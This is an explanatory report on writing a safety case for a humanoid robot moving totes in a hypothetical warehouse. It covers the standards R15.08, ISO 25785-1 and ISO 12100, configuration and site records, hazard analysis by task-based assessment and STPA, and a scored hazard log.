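# Building and accepting a safety case for one humanoid robot doing one job at one site

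## What a safety case is and why walking robots strain the usual methods

A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a given use in a given operating environment. Engineers write it before a hazardous system goes into service, someone with the power to refuse approval reviews it, and the operator revises it for as long as the system runs. Operators of nuclear plants, offshore platforms and railways have worked this way for decades. The practice is new for humanoid robots, which have a torso, two arms and usually two legs. A small number of these robots do paid work in warehouses and factories. The best documented ones work behind barriers, and at least one maker now plans to remove the barriers.

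The practice took shape in Britain. After a reactor fire at Windscale in 1957, Parliament introduced licensing for nuclear sites, and the licence holder had to justify the safety of its plant to an inspectorate. The offshore industry followed after explosions and fire destroyed the Piper Alpha oil platform in the North Sea in 1988 and killed 167 people. Lord Cullen, who led the public inquiry, recommended that operators submit a safety case for every installation, and 1992 regulations made this compulsory. The reasoning was that nobody writing general rules can foresee how a particular platform will fail, and that the company running it is best placed to find out and should have to show how it reached its conclusions.

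### Claim, argument and evidence

Suppose someone lends a neighbour a stepladder to change a hallway bulb. The claim is that the ladder is safe enough for that job. The evidence is a label with a load limit of 150 kg, the neighbour's weight of 80 kg, a check of the hinge lock and rubber feet, and a level, dry floor. No single fact establishes the claim, so an argument has to connect them. A stepladder injures people by breaking, folding, sliding or tipping. The load limit addresses breaking, the lock addresses folding, the feet and floor address sliding, and the bulb hangs low enough to reach without leaning out and tipping the ladder. If anyone can name another way to get hurt, such as a door that opens onto the ladder, the argument is incomplete, however good the label is.

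A hazard is a potential source of harm, such as the height from which a person can fall off the ladder. Risk combines how likely a harm is with how severe it would be. A safety function is an action of the machine or its surroundings that keeps a risk down, such as a robot stopping when somebody opens the gate of its enclosure. Residual risk is the risk that remains once all the safeguards are in place, and "acceptably" in the definition expresses a judgement about that risk. *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)* (Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues, 2021) sets out a University of York method for arguing about the safety of learned software. It lists several possible sources for the threshold for acceptable risk: the performance of an existing system, established standards, and the views of people who know the setting well.

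People often mistake a certificate, a risk assessment or a demonstration for a safety case. A certificate shows that an assessor tested that type of robot against a standard, without knowing anything about the site where this one will work. A risk assessment lists the ways the robot could cause harm, with the likelihood and severity of each. The writer of the case can use it to work out what to argue, but it does not by itself give a reader grounds to believe that the safeguards work. A demonstration shows only that the robot did something without an accident on one occasion. People make this last mistake with humanoids more than with most machines, because so many know them from videos. *Built for the Real World*, by Agility Robotics, the maker of the warehouse humanoid Digit, points out that trade-show floors, laboratories and working factories look alike on a screen but need very different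 safety measures. The company's engineers began by asking what the robot should be safe for, where, and for whom.

If someone moves the stepladder onto a wet lawn to prune a tree, the evidence no longer supports the claim, even though the ladder hasn't changed. Software depends on context too. Hawkins and colleagues hold that safety considerations are meaningful only within a wider system and its operating context. Their example is models that predict deaths among intensive-care patients with COVID-19. These models are highly sensitive to each hospital's admission criteria, which change with demand and the number of beds, so a safety case written for one ward would not apply to another.

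A hypothetical warehouse wants one humanoid to lift plastic totes onto a conveyor, first inside a fence and later without one. For the fenced phase, the claim might be that this robot, moving totes to this conveyor inside this fence, is acceptably safe for the people who work in this building. The argument can be fairly short because nearly every serious injury the robot could cause requires a person within its reach, and the fence and its gate keep people out of reach. Most of the evidence therefore concerns the fence, the gate and the occasions when a technician has to go in. The case would hold even if the robot's software were mediocre, provided the robot cannot topple over the fence or through it. Hawkins and colleagues make the general point that safeguards that do not depend on machine learning can reduce the burden on the part that does. Without the fence, that burden returns, and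 the writer must argue that the robot detects people reliably, that it reacts in time, and that its reaction does not hurt anyone.

### How a humanoid works, and what happens when the power goes

Cameras and depth sensors on a humanoid pick out totes, shelves and people, while sensors in its joints and torso measure posture and tilt. A balance controller uses those measurements to adjust the legs many times a second and keep the robot upright. Task control sits above the balance controller and sets where the robot walks, what it grips and where it puts the load down. Engineers can write task control as explicit rules or train it from data (a learned policy), and many robots combine the two.

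Fleet software runs outside the robot and assigns the work. At logistics company GXO's warehouse in Flowery Branch, Georgia, Agility's fleet software, Arc, coordinates wheeled mobile robots and Digit as they move totes to conveyors, with the wheeled robots passing the totes to Digit, according to MoveTheNeedle.news' *Agility joins Nasdaq as Digit humanoid robots expand* (2026). Some machines also have a separate safety controller, a small dedicated computer that can override the main one. Agility put one in Digit so that a software bug or a bad decision in the main system would not go unchecked.

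Conventional machine safety relies on most machines coming to rest when the power goes off. An industrial arm bolted to the floor sags a little or locks its brakes, and a wheeled cart rolls to a halt. Cutting the power, as an emergency stop button does, is therefore the last resort behind almost every other safeguard. A walking robot has actively controlled stability, which means it must keep controlling its balance and may fall if it loses power, so cutting the power can itself be hazardous.

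*A Pathway Study for Future Humanoid Standards* (Prather and Keller, 2025), written with a study group of the engineering body IEEE, found that most existing robot standards assume a fixed or statically stable machine. In Prather and Keller's comparison, the robots most similar to humanoids are collaborative arms, which work close to people with limited force, but a humanoid can also tip over and injure somebody it was not touching. The average humanoid in the database they used weighs 66 kg. Agility's newest model, Digit 5, weighs 129 kg, according to the Australian technology site techAU.

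Agility's experience with its Digit robot shows how a safeguard borrowed from other machines can create a new risk. The third-generation Digit had only a remote emergency stop. The engineers then added a safety controller outside the robot, and found that the robot fell over when it lost communication with the controller, which they had not anticipated. Later versions carry the controller on board and make a category 1 stop. In this kind of stop, according to heise online's *Agility Robotics increases the safety of its humanoid robot Digit*, the motors keep their power until the robot has come to a gentle halt without falling. This is sensible, but the safe stop now depends on the motors and balance control still working, so the safety case has to supply evidence about them as well.

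Besides the risk of falling, a humanoid has to touch things to do its work, so it can't rely on the safety methods of the thousands of wheeled mobile robots already working among people in warehouses. Those robots stay safe by keeping their distance from things and stopping when a person comes too close. Melonee Wise, then Agility's chief product officer, explained this difference in a trade show talk reported by Tech Briefs (2025). A humanoid's sensors have to distinguish the tote it should grip from a hand resting on the tote, which is harder than detecting an obstacle. Some makers put a humanoid torso on a wheeled base, which makes balancing easier but doesn't solve this sensing problem. Standards committees are still drafting requirements for robots with actively controlled stability. Until they finish, the writer of a safety case must argue many points that a settled standard would otherwise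 cover.

### The parties

In the hypothetical warehouse, several parties contribute to the safety case or are affected by it. The maker designs the robot and states the conditions it is meant for. The integrator fits it into the application, including the position of the conveyor, the wiring of the gate, and the network that carries the stop signal. The site operator runs the warehouse and employs most of the people in it. Workers, including the night cleaner and the agency temp as well as the trained attendant, bear the physical risk. They also tend to know how people actually use an aisle, which may differ from the floor plan.

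An independent assessor, who neither designed nor bought the robot, examines the evidence. The chipmaker NVIDIA, whose safety computing platform goes into Digit 5, names TÜV Rheinland, TÜV SÜD, UL Solutions, exida and SGS among the bodies that recognise its inspection laboratory as part of their certification process. This recognition helps with components but does not show whether a particular robot is suitable for a particular aisle. The regulator, which in the United States is the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), sets legal duties and can act when an employer breaches them. The insurer prices the residual risk and may attach conditions or decline to insure the robot.

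These parties want different things from the same document. According to Prather and Keller, makers need clear criteria for proving a robot safe, customers need assurance that it will work reliably where they intend to use it, and regulators need requirements precise enough to apply consistently. Roles also overlap. GXO pays for Digit as a service and gets the robots and the fleet software from one supplier, so a maker can end up doing much of the integrator's work. Writing a sound case is awkward because it requires knowledge of both the robot and the building, and the maker knows most about the robot while the operator knows most about the building.

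### Where humanoids work in late 2026

More than five million industrial robots now work in factories, as Euronews' *Five million robots now work in factories* (2026) reported in September. Humanoids are a small fraction of that total. Nexithon Technologies' *The Humanoid Deployment Ledger* (2026) cites an estimate by Alex Zhou, founder of the robotics company LinkerBot, that buyers installed about 20,000 humanoids worldwide in 2025 and that only a few thousand at most do work, with most of the rest bought for entertainment. City News Service's *New Labor Clocks In* puts Chinese shipments at about 18,000 units for 2025 and an expected 62,500 for 2026, but shipments don't measure how many robots are working, since a shipped robot may well stand in a showroom.

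Digit, Agility's robot, has its firmest record at GXO's Flowery Branch site, where it has moved more than 100,000 totes since 2024. Agility's investor slides list three robots there. Sources disagree on how many other sites use Digit. Crowe (2026), in *Agility Robotics reports $1.8M revenue ahead of humanoid SPAC*, reported that Agility had deployed the robot at nine customer sites. Nexithon Technologies read the company's prospectus as listing nine committed facilities and counted GXO's as the only deployment that a customer had confirmed. Counting only GXO looks too strict, since the same analysis reports that the parts maker Schaeffler said three Digits work in its American plants, and that Toyota's Canadian manufacturing arm contracted for seven, with three going in as of April. Digit therefore works at somewhere between a few sites and nine, with a handful of robots at each.

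Other makers are mostly at the trial stage, mainly in car plants, according to *Андроиды выходят на смену* (2026) in the Russian business daily Vedomosti. Figure AI's Figure 02 spent eleven months loading metal parts for welding at BMW's plant in Spartanburg, South Carolina, and its successor arrived there in June 2026 to sort components onto carts. Hexagon's wheeled Aeon is on trial at BMW in Leipzig, and Mercedes-Benz has tested Apptronik's Apollo in Germany and Hungary. Boston Dynamics committed its entire 2026 output of Atlas robots to Google DeepMind and to its parent company, Hyundai.

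In China, about a dozen of Leju's Kuavo robots load parts at a bearing factory, taking 35 to 40 seconds per cycle compared with 15 for a skilled worker. Robotera has had 45 humanoids sorting parcels in a China Post trial in Hangzhou since April, with a claimed accuracy above 90%, according to *Китайская Robotera рассчитывает отправить тысячи гуманоидных роботов сортировать посылки в 2027 году* (2026). That figure measures how many parcels are handled correctly and does not directly show whether the robots could hurt anyone.

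The clear public evidence on fencing comes from Agility, which keeps every Digit in the field behind physical barriers because the robot's motion and stability put nearby employees at risk. McKinsey's *Meet your robotic coworker* describes the barriers as about waist high. Prather and Keller treat a guarded cell as the normal requirement for industrial robots, so most other working humanoids are probably behind similar barriers, though this isn't documented site by site.

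Barriers take up floor space. Daniel Diez, Agility's chief business officer, complained in Claims Journal's *Agility Unveils Humanoid That Can Work Safely Alongside People* (2026) that nobody can fit out a warehouse with 150 robots if each needs a 10-by-20 enclosure. Assuming he meant feet, the plexiglass enclosures would cover 30,000 square feet (about 2,800 square metres).

Agility unveiled Digit 5 on September 15, 2026 as its answer. The company calls the robot "cooperatively safe", an industry term meaning that it can share a space with people without handling the same object at the same moment. In the spring of 2025, Wise had said that no such humanoid existed. techAU reports that early access should begin in the first half of 2027 and general availability by the end of that year, with the European Union and the United Kingdom the first markets planned outside North America. Agility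 has built about ten Digit 5 robots. Its headline order, for 1,000 robots, comes from a single related party and depends on milestones. For now, "cooperatively safe" describes the robot's design, and there is no record yet of unfenced work at customers' sites to support the claim.

The fences will not disappear on that schedule either. GXO's next two Digit sites, in North Carolina and Tennessee, open in early 2027 with Digit 4, which has to stay behind barriers. Only Agility has publicly given a date for working without a fence, while other makers have given dates for volumes and customers. *GXO and Apptronik plan rollout of up to 1,000 humanoid robots* (Robotics & Automation News, 2026) reported that Apptronik could place up to 1,000 Apollos with GXO over four years if trials succeed, with the first due in late 2027. Boston Dynamics plans to add customers in early 2027, and Robotera wants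 thousands of robots in logistics centres that year.

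## Defining the machine, the job and the site

An assessor cannot test the claim that "this robot, moving totes to this conveyor inside this fence" is acceptably safe until someone has written down which robot it is, what it does all day and what the building is like. For example, the result of a stopping test with an empty gripper on a dry laboratory floor may not hold once the load or the floor changes.

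According to the safety magazine ISHN, the developers of the updated American standard for industrial robots are moving away from the term "collaborative robot", because how safely people can work with a robot depends on the application and the place as well as the robot's design. The same reasoning applies to the claim "cooperatively safe" on a humanoid's data sheet.

### The machine

A safety case needs a more specific description of the machine than "a humanoid", or even a product name. Atlas stands 1.9 m tall and weighs 90 kg, according to Boston Dynamics (2026), while Digit 5 is slightly shorter, at 1.81 m, but weighs 129 kg. Digit 4 weighed 140 pounds (64 kg) and carried up to 35 pounds (16 kg), according to Contrary Research, so it had less than half the mass of Digit 5. Infobae's *Así es el robot que se carga en 9 minutos* (2026) reports that Agility also replaced Digit's backward-bending,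 birdlike legs with ones that bend more like a person's and let the robot kneel, or sit with its motors off. A test of what a falling Digit 4 does to a barrier would therefore reveal little about Digit 5.

The warehouse example uses a hypothetical robot with Digit 5's published mass, height and maximum load of 22.7 kg. Everything else about it is assumed. Digit 5's published specifications may change before its release, according to Gazzetta.gr's *Το ανθρωποειδές ρομπότ που σηκώνει 23 κιλά και δουλεύει 20 ώρες σερί*.

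The writer of the case defines the machine in a configuration record, a dated list of every part, program and setting that could alter the robot's behaviour, with a serial or version number for each. The record starts with the hardware, which includes the robot itself, its motors (Digit 5 has 30), its cameras, depth sensors and tilt sensors, and its battery. The gripper needs its own entry because staff can swap it. Digit 5's tools fit a standard mounting flange, and Infobae mentions a claw-shaped hand for large containers. A longer or heavier hand shifts the robot's centre of mass and extends its reach, and may also release a tote differently when the power fails.

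The software entries cover the firmware in the motor controllers, the balance controller, task control, the safety controller's program and the fleet software. A learned policy needs a checksum as well as a name such as "tote-handling v3", because an engineer can retrain the policy on slightly different data and keep the name. The checksum is a short code computed from the policy file, and it will almost certainly change if anyone changes even one number in the file.

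Safety settings are the easiest entries to lose track of, because a technician can change them from a keyboard without changing how the robot looks. They include the speed limit, the distance at which the robot slows or stops for a person, and the list of signals that trigger a stop. Suppose a technician raises the speed limit from 1.0 to 1.3 m/s to clear a backlog. Kinetic energy grows with the square of speed, so the robot has 69% more of it at the new limit, and every stopping test in the file was run at a lower speed.

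### The job

The definition of what the robot carries needs more than a maximum load of 22.7 kg. Jeff Pratt, who chaired the committee behind the American standard for industrial mobile robots, presented draft wording for the people who install such machines in *Introduction to Industrial Mobile Robot Safety* (2022). Under that wording, a payload definition may include the maximum mass and dimensions, the permitted centre of gravity, how the load is held and the permitted types of load. In its *Spot Specifications*, Boston Dynamics recommends a load of at most 20.43 kg for its four-legged robot Spot, and warns that tall, off-centre or overhanging loads can impair performance even below that limit. A humanoid holds a tote out in front of its body, so its load is always off-centre.

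In this example, we assume closed plastic totes measuring at most 60 by 40 by 32 cm, with a gross mass of up to 22.7 kg. We also assume that the contents cannot roll or slosh, which rules out a half-empty tote of bottles. A wheeled mobile robot brings the totes to a handover point at the edge of the enclosure. The humanoid lifts each one, walks a few metres at an assumed 1.0 m/s and sets it on the conveyor. It does this for an assumed 20 hours a day.

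Those hours affect where the charging dock should go. Digit 5 runs for 90 minutes and then charges for nine, according to techAU. If the hypothetical robot does the same, 20 hours of work requires 13 or 14 charges a day and about two hours on the dock. The dock should therefore be inside the fence. If it were outside, the robot would leave through the gate more than a dozen times a day, and the fence would not protect people during those trips.

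About two hours remain for everything else, and this is when people come closest to the robot. In the example, workers enter the enclosure to clear jams, which is an ordinary part of such work. Gazzetta.gr reports Agility's figure of about 98% accuracy over 100,000 totes at GXO's site near Atlanta, which implies that something went wrong with about 2,000 of them. The figure does not separate the totes that needed a person from those the robot recovered by itself, but if even a small share needed a person, workers would be entering regularly. The job description also has to include cleaning, repairs, restarting the robot after a fault and lifting it after a fall, because a claim limited to smooth running would omit most of the time when the robot could hurt someone.

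### The site and the people responsible for it

In the United States, the R15.08 series of standards divides responsibility for an industrial mobile robot among its maker (Part 1), its integrator (Part 2) and its user (Part 3), according to the American National Standards Institute (ANSI). Here the user is the warehouse operator. The Association for Advancing Automation (A3), a trade body, develops the series, and ANSI approves it as a national standard. Part 1 dates from 2020, and A3 reaffirmed it in 2026 without technical changes. Until Part 2 appeared in 2023, integrators of mobile robots had only general requirements for industrial machinery, according to Robotics & Automation News (2023). Part 3 completed the series in 2026, as Automation World's *New ANSI Standard Completes Industrial Mobile Robot Safety Series* (2026) reported in late September.

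The maker's first duty is to document the specified operating environment (the conditions it says the robot is designed for) and to build a robot whose risk is acceptable there. The integrator then adapts the robot to a particular building, including its workstations and charging stations. Under the 2022 draft of Part 2 that Pratt presented, the integrator could add limits to the maker's environment and had to document them all. The draft also required the integrator to divide the site into zones, document how people may safely occupy each one, and test the complete system in place. If the installation created risks that the maker's instructions did not cover, the integrator had to reduce them to an acceptable level.

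The operator takes over from there. ANSI (2026) describes Part 3 as guidance for keeping risk acceptable while managing changes to the application and to the current operating environment, meaning the conditions at the site today. In practice, someone has to compare the maker's list with the building line by line, before the robot starts work and again whenever something changes.

Humanoids fit imperfectly into this series, whose division of duties applies to them much better than its technical detail does. The committee decided at the outset to include legged machines, according to the International Federation of Robotics article *New U.S. Standard Sets the Bar for Industrial Mobile Robot Safety*. The nearest category in the series is Type C, which ANSI (2023) lists as a mobile platform with a robot arm attached. But Agility Robotics is helping to write a separate technical report, R15.108,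 for robots that balance, which suggests that the existing parts do not deal fully with falling.

For a fenced humanoid, the comparison needs to cover the enclosure and a strip around it. Without the fence, it needs to cover everywhere the robot could walk, including the emergency exits. A worker has to approach a fixed arm, usually on purpose, to be in danger, but a mobile robot can approach a worker whose job doesn't involve it, and Pratt concludes that the entire facility becomes the robot's "cell". The comparison for the hypothetical warehouse might look like this, with every entry assumed.

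| Condition | Specified operating environment | Current operating environment | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Floor | Dry sealed concrete, friction coefficient at least 0.5 | Wet near the dock door in rain and after nightly scrubbing, coefficient 0.3 when wet | Mismatch |
| Slope | Up to 2% | 1%, towards a drain | Within limits |
| Lighting | 200 to 1,000 lux | Usually 300 lux, but low winter sun enters through the dock door | Measure again in winter sun |
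| Wireless | Continuous coverage along the robot's route | Weak signal behind steel racking | Mismatch until the operator adds a transmitter |
| Traffic | No forklifts on the robot's route | Forklifts pass one metre outside the fence | Within limits only while the fence stands |
| People | Trained workers | Lorry drivers and contractors cross the area | Within limits only while the fence stands |
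| Emergency routes | Robot never blocks an exit | Exit route runs outside the fence | Within limits only while the fence stands |

Three of the seven conditions hold only because of the fence. The entry for people needs particular attention because Part 1 is meant mainly for places where everyone who interacts with the robot has been trained, and a lorry driver on a first visit has not.

Some site conditions that matter to a robot look harmless to a facilities manager. Very shiny, very dark or transparent objects can mislead the sensors that a safety function depends on, so a new glass partition may affect the safety case as much as a new forklift route. The draft of Part 2 required the integrator to document limits on later additions such as mirrors and glass doors.

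### Working through a wet floor

The friction coefficient in the table is the ratio between the sideways push a floor can resist and the weight pressing down on it. The robot and a full tote together have a mass of 151.7 kg and press on the floor with a force of about 1,490 newtons. With all that weight on one foot, a floor with a coefficient of 0.5 can resist a sideways push of about 745 newtons, and a floor with a coefficient of 0.3 only about 445. If a turn or sudden stop needs more than the floor can resist, the foot will slide, and the balance controller will have to keep the robot upright while the foot is moving. A puddle can also reflect light like a mirror, which may disturb the robot's sensors.

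The robot may be able to cross the wet patch without falling, but the maker has not said that it can, and tests on dry concrete are no evidence that it can.

The operator could keep the floor dry while the robot is working. Night staff could scrub the floor when the robot is idle and restart the robot only after the floor has dried, and a canopy and matting could keep rain away from the dock door. Alternatively, the robot could be required to stop whenever the floor is wet, but the safety case would then need evidence that a person or a sensor will notice water at night. The operator could also ask the maker to test the robot on wet concrete and widen the specified environment, which would take longer but also help other customers.

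Keeping the water out is the best choice here because it works in both phases and does not depend on how well the robot balances. Another option in the fenced phase is to argue that the mismatch does not matter, because if the enclosure is empty and strong enough to contain a falling robot, a slip breaks totes but hurts nobody. That argument fails when a worker steps inside to clear a jam, unless the robot is already sitting down with its motors off, and it cannot be used at all once the fence is gone.

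### The international standard still in draft

R15.08 is an American standard. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) is writing ISO 25785-1 specifically for industrial mobile robots with actively controlled stability, whether they move on legs, wheels or something else. According to *ISO/NP 25785-1*, the proposal published by the British standards body BSI, three existing standards leave gaps: ISO 3691-4 on driverless trucks excludes balancing robots, ISO 10218 on industrial robots does not address the risks of mobility, and ISO 13482 on service robots does not address industrial sites.

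Work has moved quickly for a standards committee. According to *ISO/WD 25785-1* from ISS, Serbia's standards institute, ISO approved the project in May 2025, and comments on a working draft closed on June 21 that year. By June 2026 ISO listed the text as a committee draft at stage 30.20, which means consultation had begun. In September 2026 TecnoAndroid's *Digit 5 di Agility Robotics si accovaccia per evitare gli urti* reported that the committee was still reviewing the draft and that a vote among 89 member countries would follow. According to ISO (2026), the committee must still reach consensus, at least 75% of the members voting must approve a draft international standard, and members then hold a confirmation vote on the final draft.

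Carole Franklin, who directs standards development at A3, told an audience in Korea that the standard was due to be published around May 2028, according to ZDNet Korea. She said more than 120 experts from 17 countries were taking part. Digit 5's general release is due some months earlier, so customers could be running it without fences before the standard is published, even if the committee keeps to its schedule. DIN, the German standards body, has already opened a project to adopt the text as a European and German standard.

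Part 1 covers only the robot. A planned Part 2, which ISO will develop separately, is to cover integration, which has to account for the conveyor, the gate and the wet floor. For a warehouse starting in 2027, R15.08 remains the more useful guide to integration. The wheeled robot that brings the totes comes under a separate standard that ISO is drafting for ordinary industrial mobile robots, which excludes balancing ones. Because the two machines come under different standards, the integrator has to make sure that the handover point between them is not overlooked.

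The draft can already help check whether a site qualifies, because it covers only workplaces that exclude the public or restrict public access. A closed warehouse qualifies, but one with a customer collection counter qualifies only if the warehouse operator keeps customers out of the robot's area. The draft also excludes robots that rely entirely on a human operator to control their speed and direction, so it doesn't cover a humanoid that someone steers remotely all day.

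The draft also excludes hazards from extreme climates and freezers, from potentially explosive dust, vapour or gas, and from loads that can themselves create danger, such as acids and molten metal. A frozen-food aisle fails this check, and an ordinary shop's warehouse might too if some of its totes hold drain cleaner. The operator of such a site may still use a humanoid, but conformity with the standard would not count as evidence about the excluded hazard, and the safety case would have to deal with it from scratch. The equivalent exclusion in ISO 10218-2, as BSI gives it, covers freezers and similar conditions only when they lie outside the maker's specifications. Under the current humanoid draft, a maker could not bring a freezer within the standard just by declaring its robot fit for one.

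The hypothetical warehouse passes, assuming it is unheated but never freezing, stores only clothing and dry household goods, has no explosive atmosphere and admits no customers.

### The top claim in full

With the machine, job and site written down, the claim for the fenced phase can refer to them:

> The humanoid identified in configuration record 1 is acceptably safe for everyone who works in or visits the warehouse while it moves closed totes from the mobile robot's handover point to the conveyor, inside a fence with an interlocked gate. The claim covers totes with a gross mass of up to 22.7 kg and walking at up to 1.0 m/s for up to 20 hours a day. It also covers charging, maintenance, recovery after a fall and jam clearing by trained workers. It holds only while the operating environment stays within the limits in site record 1.

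The two record numbers let anyone see when the robot or the building no longer matches the claim, for example because a technician has installed a new gripper or the floor by the dock door is wet. The operator then has to stop the robot or show that the difference is harmless.

Removing the fence requires a new claim, with "inside a fence with an interlocked gate" replaced by a statement that the robot and people share the aisle but never handle the same tote at the same time. The new claim would need a new configuration record, because the safety settings would change, and a new site record covering every aisle the robot could enter. The robot could also walk up to the lorry drivers, whom the fence had protected without their needing to know anything about the robot.

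## Finding and ranking the hazards

The claim for the hypothetical warehouse covers ordinary tote handling, jam clearing and recovery after a fall, so the safety case has to show that someone has looked for the ways each activity could hurt a person. Engineers use methods that take them through the job in a fixed order, because a list written from memory tends to contain only the accidents its writers already know about. Two such methods are worth using for a humanoid. A task-based assessment starts from what people do near the machine, and System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) starts from the commands that people and software give.

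### Starting from the tasks

The usual task-based method for machinery comes from ISO 12100, the general standard that standards for particular machines build on. The published edition dates from 2010. The first draft of its replacement, ISO's *Safety of machinery* (2024), kept the main steps and added material on cyberattacks and on artificial intelligence whose behaviour evolves. BSI issued the third draft, *BS EN ISO 12100 Safety of machinery* (2026), for comment in July.

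An assessor begins with the limits of the machine, which are its uses, the space it needs and how long it and its parts will last. The configuration and site records already contain most of this. For jam clearing, we assume that a trained worker enters the enclosure four times a day for five minutes.

The assessor then lists the tasks, which include anything people do on or near the machine during its life, even sweeping the floor beside the fence. The steps in clearing a jam are asking the robot to stop, opening the gate, freeing the tote, going back out and restarting the robot.

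For each of these steps, the assessor identifies the hazards and when they could harm someone. A worker kneeling beside the conveyor could be hurt if the robot falls, swings its arm, or drops the tote it is holding. The conveyor rollers could trap a finger when the jammed tote comes free, and lifting 22.7 kg from a kneeling position could injure the worker's back.

Hazard identification also covers the possible states of the machine and foreseeable misuse, according to the contents list on the Greek standards body ELOT's page for the draft standard, *prEN ISO 12100*. Foreseeable misuse is behaviour that the designer did not intend but could easily have predicted. For example, a worker might lean over a waist-high fence with a broom handle to nudge the tote free, and the robot would keep running because the gate had not been opened.

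Next, the assessor estimates each risk. The probability of harm depends on how often people are exposed, how likely the dangerous event is and whether they could get out of the way. Four visits of five minutes add up to only 20 minutes of exposure a day, but a worker kneeling with their back to a 1.81 m robot has little chance of dodging it.

If the evaluation shows that the risk is still too high, the integrator reduces it in a fixed order, starting with changes to the design. For example, the integrator could move the stretch of conveyor where totes jam outside the fence, so that nobody has to go in. If design changes can't reduce the risk enough, the next step is to add safeguards, such as a gate that stays locked until the robot is sitting down with its motors off. Information, such as a warning sign, comes last because it protects people only if they read and obey it, even when they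 are tired.

The assessor repeats the process after each remedy, since remedies can create new hazards. A conveyor that passes through the fence leaves a gap big enough for an arm, and a locking gate could trap someone inside unless it has a release handle on the inside. ISO also distinguishes the residual risk that the designer leaves from the risk that remains after the user adds further measures. The warehouse therefore needs to know which risks the maker has left for it to reduce.

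### Accidents in which nothing breaks

In July 2025 a video showed an H1, a 47 kg humanoid made by the Chinese company Unitree, thrashing while it hung from a crane. The crane and robot crashed to the ground and narrowly missed the technicians. Ngo (2025), in *'Fighter' humanoid robot thrashes violently, sparking safety fears*, reported that Cix Liv of REK, the robot-combat company running the test, attributed the thrashing to running a whole-body control policy while the robot's feet were off the ground. Nobody had independently verified the video, and some viewers suspected a publicity stunt. *Towards Trustworthy Physical Intelligence* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) cites reports that blame the event on a malfunction.

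If Liv is right, the incident could have happened without anything in the robot breaking. The policy may have kept making balance corrections as if the robot were standing on a floor. heise online's *Malfunction* reports that another H1 had flailed in a Chinese factory that May while hanging from a test frame, and that engineers switched it off before it hurt anyone. OECD's *Unitree H1 Malfunction* (2025) attributes that event to badly tuned balancing software. Such events have continued, and OECD's *Humanoid Robot Malfunctions and Crashes During Beijing Robotics Events* (2026) records humanoids thrashing and hitting barriers that August.

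At the hypothetical warehouse, recovering the robot after a fall could recreate the conditions of the July accident. Staff will probably need a hoist to lift the 129 kg robot, and its feet will then be off the ground.

Nancy Leveson of MIT developed STPA for accidents of this kind, in which properly working parts interact unsafely. Analysts first agree on the losses they want to prevent, such as a death or injury, and on the conditions that could lead to them. In the jam example, the dangerous condition is a person within reach of a robot that can move or fall.

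They then draw the control structure, a diagram of who or what gives commands and what information comes back. In the assumed design, the worker presses an entry button. The safety controller makes the robot sit, cuts power to its motors and unlocks the gate, while sensors report the robot's posture and whether the gate is shut. Afterwards the worker closes the gate and presses a reset button. The controller then restores power, and the robot requests its next job from the fleet software.

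For every command in the diagram, the analysts consider four ways it could be unsafe. It might never come, come when it is dangerous, come at the wrong time, or end too soon. They then work out causal scenarios, which explain how each of these could happen, and write a rule to prevent it. The following examples, one for each type, use assumed details.

| Command | How it becomes unsafe | Causal scenario | Rule that follows |
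|---|---|---|---|
| Stop for entry | Worker does not give it | Worker frees the tote with a broom handle over the fence | Make the fence too high to lean over beside the conveyor |
| Restore motor power | Worker gives it with someone inside | One worker leaves and presses reset while another kneels out of sight behind the conveyor | Each person takes a key inside, and power stays off until every key is back |
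| Unlock the gate | Controller gives it too early | Controller relies on a timer, but a heavy tote slows the robot as it sits | Unlock only when sensors confirm that the robot is sitting with its motors off |
| Keep motor power off | Controller ends it too soon | Fleet software restarts after an update and clears the stop | Fleet software has no means of restoring power |

In the scenario with two workers, no component fails. The gate is shut, its switch reports this correctly, and the reset button works. A task-based assessor would probably also list an unexpected restart, since it is a standard machine hazard, but might consider it controlled once the gate had an interlock. Tracing what the first worker knows when pressing the button makes the second worker much harder to overlook.

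STPA, in turn, could easily miss the finger in the rollers, the strained back and the overheating battery cell, because each can happen without an unsafe command. It also does not estimate severity or likelihood, so it cannot show which problem to fix first.

### The hazard log and its scores

The findings from both methods go into one hazard log. The eight entries below are for the fenced phase of the hypothetical warehouse, and all the scores and safeguards are assumed. Severity runs from 1 (a bruise) to 4 (death). Likelihood is how often the event would happen with a person in reach, scored as 1 (less than once in ten years), 2 (once every one to ten years), 3 (one to twelve times a year) or 4 (more than twelve times a year). The scores assume a fence with a simple gate switch but none of the safeguards in the third column.

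| Hazard | Severity × likelihood | Main safeguard | Evidence needed | Owner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robot falls on a worker in the enclosure | 4 × 3 = 12 | Gate stays locked until the robot is sitting with its motors off | Repeated gate tests, including with full totes | Integrator |
| Arm crushes a worker against the conveyor | 4 × 2 = 8 | Same gate lock, and room to step clear | Gate tests and measurements of the finished layout | Integrator |
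| Robot drops a tote on someone's foot | 2 × 3 = 6 | Robot puts the tote down before it sits | Gripper tests, including power failure | Maker |
| Robot restarts with someone inside | 4 × 2 = 8 | One key per person | Trial with two people on the night shift | Operator |
| Battery catches fire | 4 × 1 = 4 | Temperature cut-off, and a dock away from the exit route | Battery test reports and a fire drill | Operator |
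| Robot loses contact with the gate or fleet software | 4 × 2 = 8 | Robot sits down by itself when the signal stops | Tests that cut the signal in many postures | Maker |
| Intruder on the control network changes settings or sends commands | 4 × not scored | Separate network, and safety settings that nobody can change remotely | Attempted break-in by hired specialists | Operator |
| Robot behaves correctly in a scene it has misperceived, such as gripping a kneeling worker's jacket as if it were a tote | 4 × not scored | Motors off whenever someone is inside | Gate tests that do not rely on the robot's cameras | Integrator |

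A fall scores high partly because of the simple gate switch. If the switch cuts the power at once, the robot may fall just as somebody walks in. The severity of 4 for crushing is deliberately pessimistic. Yang and colleagues mention a lawsuit in which Robert Gruendel, a former safety engineer at Figure AI, alleged that its robots could strike with more than twice the force needed to fracture an adult skull. The allegation concerns another maker's robot, but the top grade is sensible until this robot's maker provides measured forces.

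The last two entries have no likelihood score because there is no good basis for one. An intruder chooses when to attack, so a year without attacks is weak evidence about the next one, and nobody has a long record of how often this robot misreads a scene. If the assessor entered a 1 because nothing had happened yet, both hazards would drop to the bottom of the list. The safeguards against misperception in the fenced phase don't depend on knowing how often it happens.

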